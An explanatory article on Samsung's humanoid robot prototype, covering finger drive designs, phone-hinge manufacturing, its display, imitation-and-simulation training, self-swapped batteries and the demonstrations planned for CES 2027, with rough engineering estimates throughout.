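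Motors in the hand also add weight that the shoulder must support. According to The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026), citing the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, each of Samsung's hands has 20 motors. If each motor and its gears weighed 20 grams, together they would add 400 grams to the hand. With the arm stretched out and the hand 60 cm from the shoulder, the shoulder would need about 2.4 N·m of torque just to hold them up, compared with about 1.4 N·m if they were in the forearm, 35 cm away.

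A linkage is a chain of stiff bars joined by pivots, like the mechanism that moves a car's windscreen wipers. A motor in the palm can push one bar, which turns the first joint, and further bars carry the movement along the finger. The bars can push as well as pull and hardly stretch, but they need room to swing. Designers often link the last two joints so that they bend together, which saves a motor but means the fingertip can't bend on its own.

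| | Tendons | Actuator at each joint | Linkages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Can be high, because large motors fit in the forearm | Limited by the motor that fits at the joint | Can be high, in both directions |
| Friction | High, and it varies with the hand's position | Mostly in the gears | Usually low at each pivot, but there are many pivots |
| Size | Slim fingers, bulky forearm or palm | Thicker, heavier fingers | Slim to medium fingers, crowded palm |
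| Repair | Somebody has to rethread and tighten a worn cable | A technician may be able to swap one joint or finger | No cables to tighten, but worn pivots become loose |

Ease of repair may matter as much to a factory as strength. If a cable inside the hand breaks, the robot may be unusable until a technician rethreads the cable and calibrates the hand. A finger that detaches as a unit could be much quicker to replace, but Samsung has not said that its robot's fingers detach this way.

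### What the phone hinges contribute

Kim and iNews24 wrote that the hands use precision machining and assembly methods that Samsung developed while mass-producing hinges for folding phones. By 6 December, The Korea Daily was describing this as hinge technology "adapted for the robot's joints". That wording may overstate the connection to Galaxy phones, because it sounds more as if Samsung had put phone hinges into the fingers.

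The methods are useful whichever way the fingers move. The effect of looseness in a joint grows with distance, so a tenth of a degree at the knuckle moves a fingertip 8 cm away by about 0.14 mm. If the next two joints, 4.5 and 2.5 cm from the tip, are equally loose, the total can reach 0.26 mm, which could be enough to make a small plug catch on the edge of its socket. A company that makes tiny, tight hinges by the million should be good at reducing this looseness. But a phone hinge has no motor and carries little load, so the experience helps less with gears that have to press, twist and survive knocks.

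### Do the two accounts conflict?

The November articles don't directly contradict mt.co.kr, which wrote that Samsung was developing a tendon drive, not that the robot in the August demonstration used one. The November articles describe the robot that the board saw. Samsung could have been working on both designs all along.

The design could have changed between August and November, but this seems less likely because the office would have had to rebuild the hand and adapt its control software in under four months, while preparing for two important visits. Alternatively, a reporter might have used "directly connected" to mean that each joint has its own motor, even if a cable links the two.

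The 20-motor figure fits joint actuators well, since five fingers with four joints each would need exactly 20. It doesn't rule out tendons, because a tendon hand can also have one motor per joint. The two robots might also well have different hands, since one is compact and meant for delicate work and the other is larger and meant for heavier work.

Samsung is most likely developing different hand designs in parallel, and the robot going to Las Vegas probably uses joint actuators. Visitors may be able to see whether its hand is tendon-driven, because that design usually has slim fingers and a thick forearm.

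### The screen and the training

The prototype has a flexible external display, like those in folding phones, that shows the robot's status and helps it communicate with people. The Korea Daily reported that the robot's face has a flexible OLED panel from Samsung Display, which is probably the same screen. Each pixel in an OLED panel makes its own light, so the panel needs no backlight and can be thin enough to curve around a head.

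A screen has a use in a factory. When a robot stops, a worker nearby can't easily tell whether it has finished, is waiting for a part or has failed. A screen could show which, and could also warn workers before the robot moves its arm. A few coloured lights could do much of this more cheaply, so the screen may be partly for show, or for the homes Samsung wants to reach later.

Both Korean accounts also say that Samsung trained the robot to move naturally by combining imitation of people with practice in simulation. A robot that learns only by trial and error may adopt movements that are jerky or strain its joints, and human examples can help prevent this.

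Engineers often combine the two methods in a single score. During each moment of practice the software receives a reward such as

*r* = *w* · *r*<sub>imitation</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *r*<sub>task</sub>

where the first part is high when the robot's joints stay close to a recorded human movement, the second is high when the job is going well, and *w*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For the camera, a high *w* would produce a hand that moves very like a person's but might miss the button. A low *w* might produce one that always presses the button, perhaps with a knuckle. Samsung may instead use imitation first and simulation afterwards.

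### Batteries

The December reports added many details about the robot's power supply, nearly all from one article in TheElec, a Korean electronics trade publication. Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026) relayed the main figures. The robot carries two removable Samsung SDI battery packs, each with about 40 cylindrical 5,000 mAh cells that store 700 to 800 watt-hours in total. It runs for two to four hours before it has to swap the packs, which it does itself at a charging dock.

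The figures are consistent with each other. Forty cells of 5 amp-hours at a typical 3.6 volts store 720 watt-hours, near the bottom of the reported range. Two such packs would supply an average of 720 watts for two hours or 360 watts for four. The running time is ordinary for a humanoid. Digital Today gave an industry average of two to four hours, falling to one or two when the robot walks and lifts continuously.

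With two battery packs, the robot can presumably remove one while the other keeps it switched on. Ubergizmo called the swap "instant", but Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*, reported that it takes ten minutes, a noticeable difference over a day.

| | Work between swaps | Time for a swap | Time lost in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's robot, as reported | 2 hours | 10 minutes | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
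| Samsung's robot, as reported | 4 hours | 10 minutes | about 58 minutes |
| Atlas, heavy lifting | 2 hours | 3 minutes | about 35 minutes |
| Atlas, ordinary work | 4 hours | 3 minutes | about 18 minutes |

The Atlas times come from 최 of iNews24. The comparison is natural because Samsung's engineers are reportedly measuring their robot against Atlas. The ten minutes may include the walk to the dock, which would make the gap smaller than it looks.

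Samsung SDI's solid-state battery could eventually reduce the number of swaps. The company began sending samples for humanoids to several customers in September and hopes to sell the battery from the second half of 2027. It expects the battery to run a humanoid for up to eight hours, about one factory shift. The cylindrical cells in TheElec's report suggest that Samsung didn't want to wait for the solid-state battery.

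### What Samsung plans to show in Las Vegas

CES runs from 6 to 9 January 2027. According to The Korea Daily, Samsung will ship the robot to the United States in mid-December and plans to have it screw in a light bulb, make its fingers dance, and sort objects and hand them over. These details also come from the JoongAng Ilbo report. Samsung may still change the programme.

The light bulb is the most interesting of these. The robot has to line up the bulb with the socket, feel whether the thread has caught, and turn the bulb without crushing or dropping it. If the last turn takes 0.3 N·m and the bulb has a radius of 3 cm, the fingertips need a combined sideways force of 10 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they have to squeeze with at least 20 newtons in total, or about 7 each for three fingers, to avoid slipping.

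A bulb may also need three full turns. A hand that can turn it only half a turn at a time has to regrip it five times, and a poor grip at any point can tilt the bulb. T-Rex, an AI system from Nvidia and Panasonic, did well overall but scored relatively low on installing light bulbs, according to The Korea Daily. The finger dance is much easier to judge. It will show that the fingers can move separately, but the robot could replay a fixed sequence because it doesn't have to touch anything.

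Samsung will have competition at the show even in its chosen field. LG's invitation, published on 1 December, shows its CLOiD robot on two legs instead of wheels, and 박 reported that LG had been testing CLOiD in its washing machine factory in Tennessee. Yonhap still expected LG to present CLOiD mainly as a home robot.

Many basic facts about Samsung's robot were missing or unconfirmed in early December:

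| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | One model is compact and one human-sized; no measurements |
| Walking speed | Nothing |
| Battery life | Two to four hours, according to TheElec; not confirmed by Samsung |
| Autonomy | Not known whether a person steered the robot in any of the private demonstrations |
| Price | Nothing |
| Parts from Rainbow Robotics | The press calls the robot Samsung's own development; no parts list is public |

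On 30 November China announced that exports of some walking robots, and of key components, software and technology for them, will require licences from 29 December. If Samsung's prototype depends on Chinese motors or gears, the controls could slow the building of more robots.

CES should answer some of these questions. Visitors can easily estimate the robot's height and time how long it takes to change a bulb. Autonomy is harder to judge by watching, because an operator with a headset and gloves may be controlling the robot from another room. Letting a visitor move the socket or bring a different bulb would be a better test. If the robot dropped a bulb, visitors could also see whether it detected the drop and tried again or continued the turning motion without the bulb.

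Reliability is the hardest quality of a robot to judge at a trade show. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten attempts without a mistake, and would look perfect to most spectators. Even if Samsung's robot fitted a bulb every five minutes, eight hours a day, for all four days, it would make only 384 attempts. If it never failed, one could be fairly confident that its failure rate was below about 0.8 per cent, which is still some 80 times the rate that Kris Hauser said factories want.

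A good demonstration also doesn't mean that a product is close. At CES 2026, robots folded laundry, carried free weights and played ping pong in front of more than 140,000 visitors, but S&P Global (2026) called the show a "decidedly unhurried step forward". Hyundai presented the product version of Atlas there, two years before it plans to put the robot to work in Georgia.
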